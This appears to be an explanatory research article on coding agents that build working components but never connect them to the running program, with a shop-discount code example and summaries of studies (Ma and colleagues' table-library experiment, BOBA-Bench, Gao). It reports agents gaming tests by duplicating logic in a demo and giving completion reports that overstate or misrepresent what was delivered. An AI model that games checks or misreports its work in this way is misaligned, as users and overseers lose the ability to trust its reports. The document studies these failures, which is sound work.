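# Coding agents that build components but never connect them to the working system

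## What does it mean for a component to be built but not connected?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands, and decides for itself when to stop. People use these agents to add features, fix faults and sometimes write whole programs, often without reading every line of the resulting code. An agent can fail by writing a new part of a program, testing that part, and reporting the task as done without ever making the program use it. The program then behaves exactly as it did before, even though the new part works.

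A component is a function, class, module, service or interface element that does one job inside a larger program. It is connected when the running program uses it and its result affects what the program does. A component that has no such effect is unconnected, even if it passes its own tests. Developers say that such a component is not "wired in".

### The agent and the software around it

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a project, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its tools, runs its commands and passes on its final message. Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, compares the model to an engine and describes the agent as a control loop around it that determines what to inspect next, which tools to call and when to stop. Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, lists four necessary parts: the loop itself, tools for inspecting and changing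 the project, a way to manage what text the model is given at each step, and controls, such as limits and checks, that do not depend on the model following instructions.

Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, works in a loop of gathering context, acting and verifying the results until the work is done. The user can supply a check for the agent to run, such as a test suite or a screenshot comparison. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, writes in its glossary that without such a check, "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself." When the loop ends, the agent sends the user a completion report, a closing message that describes what it built and whether the task is done.

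### A discount that no customer gets

Suppose an online shop wants to take 10% off orders above 100. The shop already has a function that runs when a customer presses the "Pay" button:

```python
# checkout.py (already in the shop)
def checkout(cart):
    total = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    charge_card(total)
```

The agent adds two files, one with the new rule and one with four tests of it:

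```python
# pricing.py
def apply_discount(total):
    if total > 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total

# test_pricing.py
from pricing import apply_discount

def test_order_of_120():
    assert apply_discount(120) == 108

def test_order_of_200():
    assert apply_discount(200) == 180

def test_order_of_exactly_100():
    assert apply_discount(100) == 100

def test_small_order():
    assert apply_discount(40) == 40
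```

All four tests pass, and the agent reports that the discount is in place. But it never edited `checkout()`, so a customer with an order of 120 still pays 120 instead of 108. `apply_discount()` itself needs no changes. The missing work is an import and one changed line, `charge_card(apply_discount(total))`.

In program analysis, an entry point is a place where execution starts from outside, such as a main function, a web route or, here, the handler of the "Pay" button. A call graph is a map of which functions call which others. The Go Blog's *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* describes how a tool for the programming language Go builds one. The tool starts at the main function, adds every function that main calls, then every function those call, and continues until it finds no new ones. Code that a chain of calls from an entry point can execute is reachable, and the rest is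 dead code. In the shop, the button's handler calls `checkout()`, which calls `charge_card()`, but none of them calls `apply_discount()`.

The four tests still pass because they import the function directly from `pricing.py` and never use the button. Bender's *Testing Overview* describes an automated test as a small piece of code that calls into an isolated part of a larger system, usually with a known input, and verifies the result. These four are unit tests, which Google's *Testing for Reliability* defines as tests of a separable unit, such as a class or function, independently of the larger system that contains it.

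An integration test exercises several components together through their real connections. For the shop, it could put a cart worth 120 through `checkout()`, with a stand-in for the card company, and check that the amount charged is 108. An end-to-end test uses the whole program as a customer would, by opening the shop in a browser, buying goods worth 120 and reading the receipt. Graves writes in *Larger Testing*, an account of practice at Google, that unit tests give confidence in individual functions and modules, while larger tests give more confidence that the overall system works. The agent's four tests are sound, and the shop should keep them once the discount is live, but they check only the arithmetic and can't show whether any customer gets the discount.

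### Four forms of the gap

The shop as it stands has the simplest form of the problem, (a), in which nothing in the program calls the component. A text search for `apply_discount` finds only its definition and its tests.

In form (b) the component has a caller, but nothing uses the caller. Say the agent had also written this:

```python
# orders.py
def price_order(cart):
    return apply_discount(sum(item.price for item in cart))
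```

If no other code calls `price_order()`, the customer still pays 120. But the text search now finds a call outside the tests, and a reviewer who stops there will think the discount is live. To be sure, the reviewer has to trace the chain of callers back until it reaches an entry point or ends. People also mistake called code for code that runs. The Go Blog describes how the engineers behind gopls, which provides Go support in code editors, would carefully rewrite a function to suit all its existing callers, then discover that one of those callers never ran.

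Form (c) gets as far as execution. The program calls the component and throws away the result:

```python
def checkout(cart):
    total = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    apply_discount(total)
    charge_card(total)
```

`apply_discount()` returns a new number and leaves `total` unchanged, so the function runs on every order but the customer still pays 120. A call graph would show the function as reachable, and a coverage tool would count these lines as executed. Bender makes the general point that a test can run a line without checking whether the line did its job. In a less obvious version, the code writes "discounted total: 108" to a log file and then charges the full price. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 25 modules in an agent system, found real cases of forms (b) and (c). It counted a value as reaching the output only if the value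 influenced control flow or returned content. By that standard the log entry doesn't count as a connection, which seems right, since the shop asked for a lower price.

In form (d) a second copy of the logic runs in the component's place:

```python
def checkout(cart):
    total = sum(item.price for item in cart)
    if total > 100:
        total = total * 0.9
    charge_card(total)
```

In form (d), the customer does pay 108 and even an end-to-end test passes, but `apply_discount()` still has no effect on anything. If someone later raises the discount to 15% in `pricing.py` and updates the unit tests, the tests will pass but customers will still get 10%. If the shop wanted a function that its phone app could share, the problem is immediate, because the code that people have seen working is not the function the shop asked for. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) documents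 real cases in which agents that had to deliver a reusable library put the tested behaviour into a demonstration program and left the library unused. How serious form (d) is therefore depends on the request, and for a user who cares only about today's price, it just makes the code less tidy.

A milder problem related to form (d) is duplication, where an agent rewrites logic that a project already contains instead of calling it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) measures how often this happens while the tests pass. Duplication doesn't necessarily leave anything unconnected, since the older function may still have other callers.

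In all four forms, replacing the body of `apply_discount()` with code that returns the total unchanged makes no difference to what the customer pays. The order of 120 still costs 120 in forms (a), (b) and (c), and 108 in form (d). If the agent had connected the function, the price would have risen from 108 to 120. Replacing a component's body with one that does nothing, then rerunning the tests to see whether anything changes, is called a no-op ablation. Its result depends on which tests are rerun. The relevant tests here are those that go through the shop, because the agent's own unit tests for orders of 120 and 200 call the function directly and would fail in every case.

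### Faults that look similar

A stub is a function with a name but no working body. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) labels an agent's work incomplete when it leaves a target function empty or with an explicit "not implemented" error. If `apply_discount()` were a stub, the agent's own unit tests would fail straight away, and a `checkout()` that called it would crash or try to charge a meaningless amount. This is the reverse of the discount example, in which the function works but nothing calls it.

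Agents also sometimes write calls to functions that do not exist. If `checkout()` called an `apply_promotion()` that nobody had written, the shop would not compile in Go, and in Python it would raise an error the first time a customer pressed "Pay". This fault is therefore usually easy to notice, unless the surrounding code catches the error and falls back on something else. Chen and colleagues found a module that fell back on every call because it relied on a method that did not exist. If the shop caught the error and charged full price, customers would see the same result as in form (a).

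Code left behind after a change is harder to distinguish from an unconnected component, because the two can look identical. Suppose `checkout()` used a `spring_sale()` function until April, and nobody deleted the function afterwards. A call graph would show no path to either `spring_sale()` or the new `apply_discount()`. But `spring_sale()` once did its job and no current request depends on it, whereas somebody has just asked for the discount. The call graph alone can't show this difference, but the project's version history usually can.

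It also cannot identify code deliberately prepared for a later step. Developers often split a job, and a user may ask for the discount function today, planning to change `checkout()` tomorrow. The files would match form (a) even though the agent had done what the user wanted, so one has to read the request to judge this case. If the later change is never made, programmers call the result speculative generality.

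### Why a library needs a program around it

A library is code for other programs to use, and it has no entry point of its own. If the shop's owner published `pricing.py` for other shops to install, it would be normal for `apply_discount()` to have no caller anywhere in that package.

When a tool traces calls, a report that a component is reachable also means little unless the reader knows which program the tracing started from. According to the manual for the tool described above (The Go Authors, 2023), the analysis starts only from executable packages, but an option adds test programs, which have entry points too. The Go Authors warn that tests sometimes use functions that would otherwise appear dead. If the shop's code were traced with its tests included, the four unit tests would make `apply_discount()` look alive.

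For a library, "connected" has to mean connected in a program that uses it, either a real customer's shop or a demonstration that stands in for one. Ma and colleagues had to test their table library this way because table components show no behaviour until a page displays them. Mentioning the library was not enough to count as using it, so a demonstration that imported a name only to label a variable's type did not count.

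*PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, applies a similar rule to bug reports by requiring a demonstration of a bug to go through a public entry point. Importing the suspect function and feeding it a crafted input shows only that the function misbehaves on that input, which is "a weaker claim than reachability". The four unit tests likewise show only that the component works on the inputs they give it, not that the running system can reach it.

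### The missing connection and the word "done"

The discount example contains two separate facts. `checkout()` does not use the new function, and the agent told the user that the discount was in place. If the agent had left the same files but written "`apply_discount()` is ready and tested, but `checkout()` does not call it yet", it would have handed over unfinished work honestly, and the user could have asked for the missing line of code.

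An agent that leaves its work broken may or may not claim success. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes several attempts by two models at one issue in Django, a framework for building websites. In one attempt, the model Devstral added a name that the file never imported to a function that the test runner needs at startup. Neither of the two requested test suites reached its test, so the outcome was unknown, but Devstral claimed a fix anyway. Three attempts by the model Qwen at the same issue also blocked startup, and all three ended without claiming success. One issue can't show how often each happens, but because both can, Gao records four things separately: which check the task called for, whether execution entered the target code, the outcome, and what the agent claimed.

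One can check whether the component is connected by tracing the calls from the "Pay" button, or by buying goods worth 120 and looking at the charge. The source files don't record what the agent told the user, so that evidence has to come from the agent's closing message.

Some studies collect both, but their failure rates do not show how often components are left unconnected. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), ten agents worked through chains of 20 requests and submitted each request when they considered it complete. The researchers then ran hidden tests, whose source the agents could not read. Between 66% and 84% of requests passed, depending on the agent. In most of the remaining cases, the agent had reported the work as done when it was not. However, a hidden test can fail for any reason. A discount that starts at 100 instead of above 100 fails, as does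 a discount that no code calls. The rate of unconnected components could also be higher than the failure rate, since a duplicate of form (d) charges the right price and passes.

Counting dead functions in a project has the opposite weakness. The count includes functions written for last spring's sale and next week's feature along with the one for the discount, and it doesn't show whether anyone said any of them was finished.

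## What happened when agents were asked for a library but tested through a demo?

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues at Microsoft published a controlled experiment that repeatedly produced form (d), the duplicate that runs in the component's place. They asked two coding agents to rebuild an existing table component as a reusable library, and in some runs let the agents use a set of otherwise hidden tests. Agents that used the tests passed nearly all of them. But in 7 of the 12 runs with test access, at least one major part of the library was unused or missing, because the agent had written the tested behaviour into a demonstration program instead.

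### The task and the tests

The original table belongs to Fluent UI, the interface library behind Office 365 and Teams. It has about 5,800 lines of code and works with React, a framework for building web pages out of components. The agents had to reproduce it in Angular, a framework that organises code differently. They could read the React source, which served as the specification. Where the written task was unclear, they had to match the React table's behaviour.

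The task description required "standalone, reusable building blocks" and prohibited one large demo. It also specified where each feature belonged. For example, sorting and selection belonged in Angular services, which are classes whose data and logic any component can use.

The 222 tests controlled a web browser automatically and needed a demo running on the agent's machine. They opened the demo's pages, clicked column headers, dragged column edges and checked the results. The agent could choose how to build the demo, but it had to follow the conventions of Storybook, a tool that shows interface components on small separate pages called stories.

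An agent with access to the tests could run them with a single command. It could see each test's name, such as "sort arrow moves to clicked column", and whether it passed, but not the test code. The React original passes all 222 tests, and a correct Angular version would too, so no test rewarded wrong behaviour. But the tests checked only what the demo did, so an agent could pass the sorting tests either by putting the sorting logic in the library and having the demo use it, or by writing the logic directly into the demo.

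Ma and colleagues ran each model three times under each of three sets of instructions, making 18 runs:

- **No tests.** The agent had to check its work against the React original and stop when it believed the work was complete and correct.
- **Tests, cautious prompt.** The agent could also run the tests, with a warning to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests, looser prompt.** The warning was gone, and the instructions directed the agent to run the tests, fix whatever failed and run them again.

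The models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both run in GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial command-line harness. The agents started without any project code and chose their own tools and file layout. No run hit a time limit, so every agent chose when to stop, and its last message was a real completion report.

### How the researchers checked whether the demo used the library

The audit covered four subsystems of the table: row selection, sorting, column resizing, and grid navigation (moving between cells with the keyboard). Each has to store some state, such as the current column widths, so each has logic that an agent can put in either the library or the demo. The researchers left out purely visual features, such as font sizes, because those features have no such logic.

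For each subsystem, the researchers first looked for a method in the library that stores and changes the relevant data. Drawing the controls was not enough. In one Claude run, the library drew the handle at the edge of a column and passed on how far the user had dragged it, but only the demo worked out the new width. Next, they found the demo that the tests opened. Finally, they counted the places where the running demo used the library's version of the subsystem. The result was one of three verdicts, to which the researchers gave the codes ND, L2 and L1:

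- **Connected (ND).** The library has the logic and the demo uses it.
- **Dead (L2).** The library has the logic, but the demo never uses it and runs a copy of its own.
- **Absent (L1).** The library has no such logic, and the behaviour exists only in the demo.

Strictly speaking, only the dead subsystems are unconnected components. The absent ones are missing altogether, though someone trying the demo would notice no difference.

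The researchers published a script that repeats the audit for the 12 runs with test access and reproduces all 48 verdicts. The script counts any match with a library name as a use, and a single use is enough for a verdict of "connected". A demo that sorted one page with the library and five pages with its own copy would still count as connected, so the audit is more likely to miss copies than to report copies that don't exist.

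### Scores went up while parts of the library dropped out

This table summarises the results that Ma and colleagues report. Each row covers three runs, and therefore 12 subsystem verdicts.

| Instructions | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with a dead or absent subsystem | Connected / dead / absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| No tests | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
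| Cautious prompt | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 12 / 0 / 0 |
| Cautious prompt | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 | 6 / 6 / 0 |
| Looser prompt | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 8 / 3 / 1 |
| Looser prompt | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 | 2 / 3 / 7 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They wrote between 1 and 11 files of unit tests per run, but these did not exercise the clicking and dragging that the browser tests covered. One Claude agent considered testing more thoroughly in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library later failed 33 of the browser tests.

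To get these scores, the researchers had to write a small host program for each of the six libraries. In one GPT run, their host program was supplying navigation behaviour that the library lacked, and removing that behaviour cut the score from 170 to 148. They estimate the remaining error at between 1 and 8 behaviours per run, far too small to close the gap with the agents that used the tests.

When agents had access to the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The agents also worked much longer. Claude took 17 to 27 minutes per run without the tests. With them, it took 65 to 221 minutes and ran the tests 35 to 114 times. In four of Claude's six runs with access, every audited subsystem was connected and every test passed. Judged only by their behaviour, those four libraries are the best in the experiment, so access to the tests did not have to lead to copying.

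Of the 48 verdicts from runs with access, 12 were "dead" and 8 were "absent". GPT accounted for 16 of these 20 and Claude for 4. Five runs had at least one dead subsystem and three had at least one absent subsystem, including one Claude run that had both.

The problem also varied by subsystem. Selection was dead or absent in seven runs, sorting and resizing in six each, and grid navigation in only one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the code's structure may explain this but leave the question open. The task called for grid navigation as Angular directives, which add behaviour to an element when the developer attaches them in the page's markup. Sorting and selection were services, which a demo has to import, supply with data and read results from. Agents plausibly used the library where doing so took one extra word in the markup and wrote their own code where it took more.

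The React original also lets programs manage this data themselves. According to npm's *react table*, the library's page for developers who install it, the library supplies a default function for handling sorting and selection but puts users under "no obligation" to use it. A program that displays the table and keeps its own record of the sort order is therefore using the React library in a normal way. That makes a demo with its own sorting code less strange than the shop that calculates its discount twice. The agent still should have built the absent subsystems, because the task listed sorting, selection and column sizing among the features to rebuild. Another program could perhaps use the dead subsystems successfully, but the agent's test results don't show whether it could.

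Even a fully connected library could lack what a user needs to install it. All three Claude libraries built without the tests included the file that Angular's tools use to package a library and 10 or 11 files of unit tests. The six built with access to the tests had neither this file nor any unit tests, even the four with all subsystems connected. Claude chose other build tools in most of those six runs, which explains part of the difference in packaging but not the missing unit tests.

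### Switching the library off

Reading source code can mislead, so Ma and colleagues checked the "dead" verdicts with a no-op ablation. They disabled the library method that stores and changes a subsystem's data, then reran that subsystem's tests against the agent's own demo.

Two runs under the looser prompt make the clearest comparison. Claude's first run and GPT's first run both scored 222 overall and passed all 29 resize tests. In simplified form, their demos handled a dragged column edge like this:

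```typescript
// Claude's demo: the library decides the new width
onDrag(change) {
  sizing.setColumnWidth(column, width + change);
}

// GPT's demo: the demo decides, and the library is not involved
onDrag(change) {
  width = Math.max(minimumWidth, width + change);
}
```

When the researchers disabled the library's method in Claude's version, columns stopped changing width and 12 of the 29 tests failed. GPT's library had a complete resizing service, but the demo never imported it, so all 29 tests still passed when the researchers disabled the equivalent methods.

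All 12 dead subsystems behaved like GPT's resizing. The researchers disabled them one at a time, and no test result changed. As a control, they also disabled three connected subsystems, and tests failed each time. These were Claude's resizing, grid navigation in one Claude run (passes fell from 34 to 19), and grid navigation in one GPT run (passes fell from 34 to 27). The controls show that the tests can detect a disabled library when the demo depends on it.

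The ablation leaves a few things unconfirmed. The 8 absent subsystems had no library code to disable. Of the 24 subsystems that the audit found connected in runs with a demo, the researchers disabled only 3, so the source audit is the only evidence that the other 21 were connected. The ablation also can't show whether a dead subsystem's code is correct, since no test ever ran it.

Gao found a related problem in an ordinary bug fix. The issue was that `flush()`, a method of a Django class that writes output, did nothing when it should have pushed waiting text out immediately. Qwen left that method ineffective and instead made every write trigger a flush. The project's official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks only whether a flush happened at some point. Qwen's patch passed because, as in the table demo, the wrong code produced the right result. The agent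 claimed a fix, even though the method named in the issue still had no effect.

### What the agents told the user

Ma and colleagues quote the completion reports of all three GPT runs under the looser prompt. The reports vary in how misleading they are about the delivered code.

In the first run, GPT wrote that it had implemented the library, added "selection/sort/sizing services" and passed 222 tests. All of this is accurate, and the three services are in the files. But no page of the demo imports them, so the 222 passes are not evidence that the services work, though a user who reads GPT's summary will assume they are.

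At the end of its third run, GPT reported that it had implemented the "Angular Fluent UI Table component library", again with 222 tests passed. The library is a 727-line file that draws tables but has no logic for tracking selected rows, sort order or column widths.

The second run produced no library. The agent put everything it delivered in one 1,758-line file, `app.component.ts`, and all four subsystems were absent by the audit's definition. In its completion report, the agent did not use the word "library" but claimed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing", which is close to the wording of the task. Another team that wanted this table would have to extract its code from the demo by hand.

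One of the Claude agents without access to the tests also overstated its work, calling it "complete and verified" when its library failed 57 of the 222 tests. The library was real and its logic was in the right place, so the user would have received reusable code, but with many faults.

The notes that agents wrote while working also offer some evidence, though Copilot CLI records only summaries of the model's reasoning because the providers encrypt the reasoning itself. A GPT agent without the tests planned "reusable pieces rather than a demo". In the looser-prompt run that produced the 727-line file, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and did almost exactly that. But such remarks don't reliably predict the outcome. A Claude agent under the cautious prompt also decided to check the tests for "the minimum implementation needed", yet it connected all four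 of its subsystems. It is unclear from the notes whether an agent that overstated its work knew about the gap or overlooked it.

### The agent that never ran the tests

GPT's third run under the cautious prompt differed from the rest. The agent displayed the test command's help text once but never ran the tests. It built a library, reviewed it and stopped after about 9 minutes. When the researchers supplied a host program, the library passed 161 tests, which was within the range of the runs without access. The audit found all four subsystems connected.

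Ma and colleagues conclude from this that using the tests, rather than just having them, triggers the copying. The run is weak evidence for that because it is a single case, and the agent built no demo, so it had nowhere to put a copy. They acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the "connected" verdicts reflect the missing demo and not a decision by the agent to use the library.

The run shows that an agent could ignore the tests under the cautious prompt, but it isn't evidence of the same under the looser prompt, which explicitly told the agent to run them. Ma and colleagues describe running the tests as the agents' choice under both prompts. That is hard to accept for the half of the runs with test access that used the looser prompt. The agent in this run also wrote no unit tests of its own, so it delivered a library without running either kind of test.

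### Did access to the tests cause the copying?

In the paper's main comparison, 7 of the 12 runs with the tests had a dead or absent subsystem, while none of the six runs without them did. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the seven affected runs had been spread at random among all 18, all seven would be in the group with tests only about 2.5% of the time.

An agent can leave a copy in a demo only if it builds a demo. The tests needed a demo to run, but the instructions without tests never asked for one. The "connected" verdicts for the runs without tests come from host programs that the researchers wrote to use each library. A dead subsystem was therefore very unlikely to appear in those runs, whatever the agent was inclined to do.

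An absent subsystem could have been counted as connected, and in one case it arguably was. The first Claude library built without the tests has no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys, and the researchers' host program supplied the only navigation. Ma and colleagues disclose this in a note but still list the subsystem as connected. "Absent" seems more accurate under the definition they applied to the other runs.

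They address the objection that the demo distorts the comparison. They argue that testing an interface library requires a demo, and that capable agents should know the demo is supposed to use the library, as Fluent UI's own demo pages do. If an agent ignores this standard practice, they blame the agent rather than the experiment.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the task was unfair. The agents had no instruction to copy logic into the demo, and the task description specified reusable parts. But it does not establish that the tests caused the copying. An agent asked for a library and a demo, with no tests to pass, might take the same shortcut because writing a few lines of sorting code is easier than connecting a service. Running the experiment without tests would separate the two explanations. The tests could also use a demo written by the researchers that imports the library,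 so that the agent would gain nothing by copying.

Ma and colleagues state that none of the six agents without tests delivered a demo, but the completion report of Claude's second run mentions one, a small program that "exercises both native and div modes with sort + selection". If that demo exists as described, it is the only one in the experiment built by an agent that had no tests to pass. For that run, the researchers audited their own host program rather than the demo, so their results do not show whether the demo used the library or a copy.

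The setups differed in more than access to the tests. Agents with access also received a copy of the React table's Storybook pages, which gave them a model for a demo. The looser prompt dropped the warning, told the agent to run the tests, and made passing them one of the conditions for stopping. It also left out a line, included in the other two sets of instructions, that recommended services for storing data. Copying occurred in 2 of 6 runs under the cautious prompt and 5 of 6 under the looser one, but any of these edits could explain the difference. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once and draw no conclusion from that comparison.

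One finding holds despite all of these objections and needs no comparison group. Eleven agents with access built a demo. Despite written instructions to build a reusable library, seven of them left part of the tested behaviour outside the library or duplicated it there, but still scored 221 or 222 on the tests. Passing tests through a demo that the same agent wrote is therefore poor evidence that the library works.

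### How much can 18 runs show?

With three runs per model and prompt, some differences in the table are much more reliable than others. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) repeated one machine-learning task 52 times for each of several pairings of agent and model. With only three runs, they would have ranked the weaker pairing first between 28% and 44% of the time. Larger differences take fewer runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points on a large benchmark takes about 9 runs per agent, while a single run may be enough for 10 points.

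The lowest score among agents that used the tests was 221, and the highest score without them was 189. That gap of 14 percentage points is wider than the spread between repeated runs of either model. The difference between the models is much less certain. Copying affected five of GPT's six runs with access and two of Claude's. If the model made no difference, a random split of the seven affected runs would be at least that lopsided about 24% of the time. The affected runs also split five to two between the two prompts, so the same 24% applies there.

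All 18 runs used the same task and the same harness, Copilot CLI, which gives each model its own system prompt and tools. As Ma and colleagues point out, the experiment compares two products as people use them, so a difference between them may not come from the models. The experiment shows that capable agents can get a perfect score while delivering a dead library, but it doesn't estimate how often they do so in other work.

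Other research suggests that the gap between tests and deliverable isn't limited to one table component. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features. Agents passed nearly all of the visible tests in every task, but often far fewer of the hidden ones. One cause the researchers found was that some features worked alone but did not share data with each other. They did not count how many components were left unconnected, and features can fail in combination for many other reasons, so their results support the broader pattern but not the specific fault.

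Ma and colleagues also claim more broadly that agents lack "validation self-awareness", the habit of checking a product as its users would without being told to. They say that no agent in their 18 runs showed it, though the Claude agent that reported building a demo without any tests to pass is a possible exception. The habit seems to vary a great deal between models. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its own demo from start to finish in every trial, GPT-5 did so in 53% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%. The habit would not have prevented the failure here, because a demo with its own copy of the logic still works.

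A more demanding check is to have someone else use the library. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which one agent builds a library and other agents use it to solve problems. The builder has to package the library so that it installs, and the benchmark measures how much code the library saves its users. Those users could solve the problems without it, so a useless library would not necessarily stop them, but it would save them no code. Sorting logic that exists only in the builder's demo would not help them.

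## How often do agents leave correct code unreached, and do they notice?

Eighteen runs on one table component can't show how common unconnected code is in ordinary programming work. The largest count so far comes from BOBA-Bench, a benchmark that Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon published in November 2026. Ten models worked through 55,545 graded requests. In roughly one request in 170, the agent submitted its work as complete and the new code was correct, but the part of the program under test never reached it.

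### Twenty requests in a row

BOBA-Bench replays the history of 140 open-source Python projects. Cuadron and Gupta looked for runs of commits in which the developers had changed both the code and its tests. They turned a run into a request if the new tests failed on the old code and passed on the developers' version. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests each.

For each request, a language model wrote a specification from the developers' new tests without seeing their solution. The specification had to name the functions and classes that the tests import, so that an agent could use the same names, and leave out any behaviour that the tests did not check. The requests are modest in size: the median specification has 493 words, and the developers' median change added or removed 73 lines.

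An agent starts each request in a fresh conversation, with the project as the previous request left it but no memory of that work. It can edit files, run the program and write tests before it submits. A grader then runs the hidden tests for this request and all earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and the next request arrives whether or not the tests pass. An agent is in much the same position when a user keeps asking for features without reading the code.

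Under these conditions, the models completed 51% of chains on average, meaning the final project passed every hidden test. They completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. Part of the difference comes from earlier faults, which remained at 18% of requests where nothing new went wrong. To study causes, Cuadron and Gupta therefore looked only at new failures, in which the request's own tests failed or a test that used to pass stopped passing. The models' first attempts at the chains contained 4,787 of these, or 8.6% of the graded requests.

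### A label for code that the tests never reach

A judge model, GPT-5.6-sol, assigned a cause to each new failure. It read the specification, the agent's changes and closing message, the failing tests and the developers' solution, then chose one of 17 labels. This table groups the labels as Cuadron and Gupta do. The last column shows each group's share of new failures, converted into a rate.

| Cause chosen by the judge | Share of new failures | Per 1,000 requests |
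|---|---|---|
| Existing behaviour broken | 27.8% | 24.0 |
| Part of the specification not implemented | 14.1% | 12.2 |
| Wrong logic | 10.6% | 9.1 |
| New code unreachable from the tested path | 6.9% | 5.9 |
| Other agent faults | 4.4% | 3.8 |
| Suspected fault in the benchmark | 33.3% | 28.7 |
| No label | 2.9% | 2.5 |

Unreachable code accounts for about 330 of the 4,787 failures, or 0.6% of all requests. The judge attributed a third of the failures to the benchmark, usually because a test checked for more than the specification required. Excluding those and the unlabelled cases leaves about 3,050 failures caused by the agents, and unreachable code makes up 11% of them.

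The share of failures involving unreachable code ranges from 4% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, with GLM-5.3 at 10%. These percentages understate the difference between the two Claude models, because Opus 4.8 also failed three times as often. Opus 4.8 left code unreachable about once in 70 requests, Opus 5 about once in 360, and Opus 5.5 about once in 600. This is a steep fall for models released less than four months apart, between May and September 2026, though the figure for Opus 5.5 is based on only about nine cases.

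A rate of 0.6% also adds up over a project. Ten models each attempted 280 chains of 20 requests, or 2,800 chains in total, so the 330 cases average about one for every eight or nine chains.

The label is slightly broader than "unconnected component". It also covers cases Cuadron and Gupta describe in which the agent connected the new code to the wrong place. One agent might make a feature work for values written directly into the program text but not for values built by calling a constructor, which is what the tests do. Another might attach the feature to a sibling of the function that the request named. In the shop, an agent that gave the discount to telephone orders but not to customers who press "Pay" would get this label, even though the discount function would be in use. The paper does not separate such cases from components that nothing uses.

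### How reliable is the count?

No person checked the labels. In an earlier round of labelling on the same benchmark, two judge models examined 275 failures and chose the same label for only 55% of them. They mostly described the same mechanism but labelled it differently. The labels can overlap. An agent that writes `apply_discount()` but forgets to call it from `checkout()` has left code unreachable and also left part of the specification unimplemented, and the judge used the second label twice as often. The paper also attributes 19% of failures to unverified assumptions in a chart caption, but its table puts that cause in a group that totals only 4.4%.

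A second judge, Claude Fable 5.1, which could run the agent's code, re-examined the 1,733 failures that the first judge had blamed on the benchmark or left unlabelled. It attributed 795 to faults in the tests, could not decide on 195, and attributed the other 743 to the agents, labelling 184 of these as unreachable code. Adding those 184 to the first judge's cases gives about 514, or 0.9% of requests and 14% of the failures that either judge attributed to an agent.

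Unreachable code made up a quarter of the failures that the second judge reassigned, compared with 11% of those that the first judge had attributed to agents. A likely reason is that this fault is hard to recognise by reading the code. The new function looks right, so when the test fails, the test seems to be at fault until someone runs the program and sees that it never calls the function.

Hidden tests also miss some unconnected code. The specification names the functions the tests import, so a test can call a new function directly, as the four discount tests do, and pass even if the rest of the program never uses it. A duplicate of form (d) can also pass. Missing these cases makes the count too low, while including features attached to the wrong place inflates it as a measure of strictly unconnected components. The data don't show which error is larger.

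It is also unclear whether the agent is at fault when no test covers the connection. The model that wrote the specifications was instructed to leave out anything the tests did not check, so if the developers tested only the discount function, the agent may never have been asked to change `checkout()`.

The projects also limit how widely the result applies. They are all in Python, and the median project had only 424 lines of code when its first chain began, so there were few places where a new function could need connecting. In 38% of the requests, the developers' own solution added no function or class. Even if all 330 cases came from the remaining requests, the rate there would be only about 1%. A large commercial system with many entry points might have a very different rate.

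### Do the agents notice?

The agents in BOBA-Bench tested their work before submitting it 97% of the time, but a passing test run predicted only a slightly higher chance of success. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, against 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures came after a passing run, these figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without one.

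These rates cover every kind of failure, and Cuadron and Gupta do not report them separately for unreachable code. But an agent's own unit tests should help least with unreachable code, since they call the new function directly.

Among 600 submissions from five models, half of them failures, an agent's claim of success was no evidence that it had succeeded. The last test run before submission passed in 78% of the failures and 73% of the successes. The agent's closing message claimed success in 79% of the failures and 70% of the successes. One model, Claude Fable 5, accounts for much of the gap in claimed success, so the data do not show that agents claim success more often when they fail.

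In at least 43 of the 300 failures (14%), a test that later failed in grading had already appeared by name in the output of the agent's own test runs. The test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it, but the agent submitted anyway. The true share may be higher because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

Agents rarely fix their mistakes later. Of the tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% ever passed again, usually within one or two requests. For three of the models, Cuadron and Gupta gave the agent the same request twice, once on top of its own failed work and once on top of the developers' code. The agent failed between 9 and 19 percentage points more often on its own failed work. The difference almost disappeared when they compared human code with agents' code that had passed every test, which suggests that undetected mistakes caused the extra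 failures, not a generally worse style of programming.

### Can another model catch the mistake?

One possible remedy is to have a second agent review the work. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong submissions from each of the ten models and paired each with a correct submission by the same model for the same request. All ten models then reviewed every submission without knowing which model had written it. The reviewers could run the code and write tests, and nearly all did.

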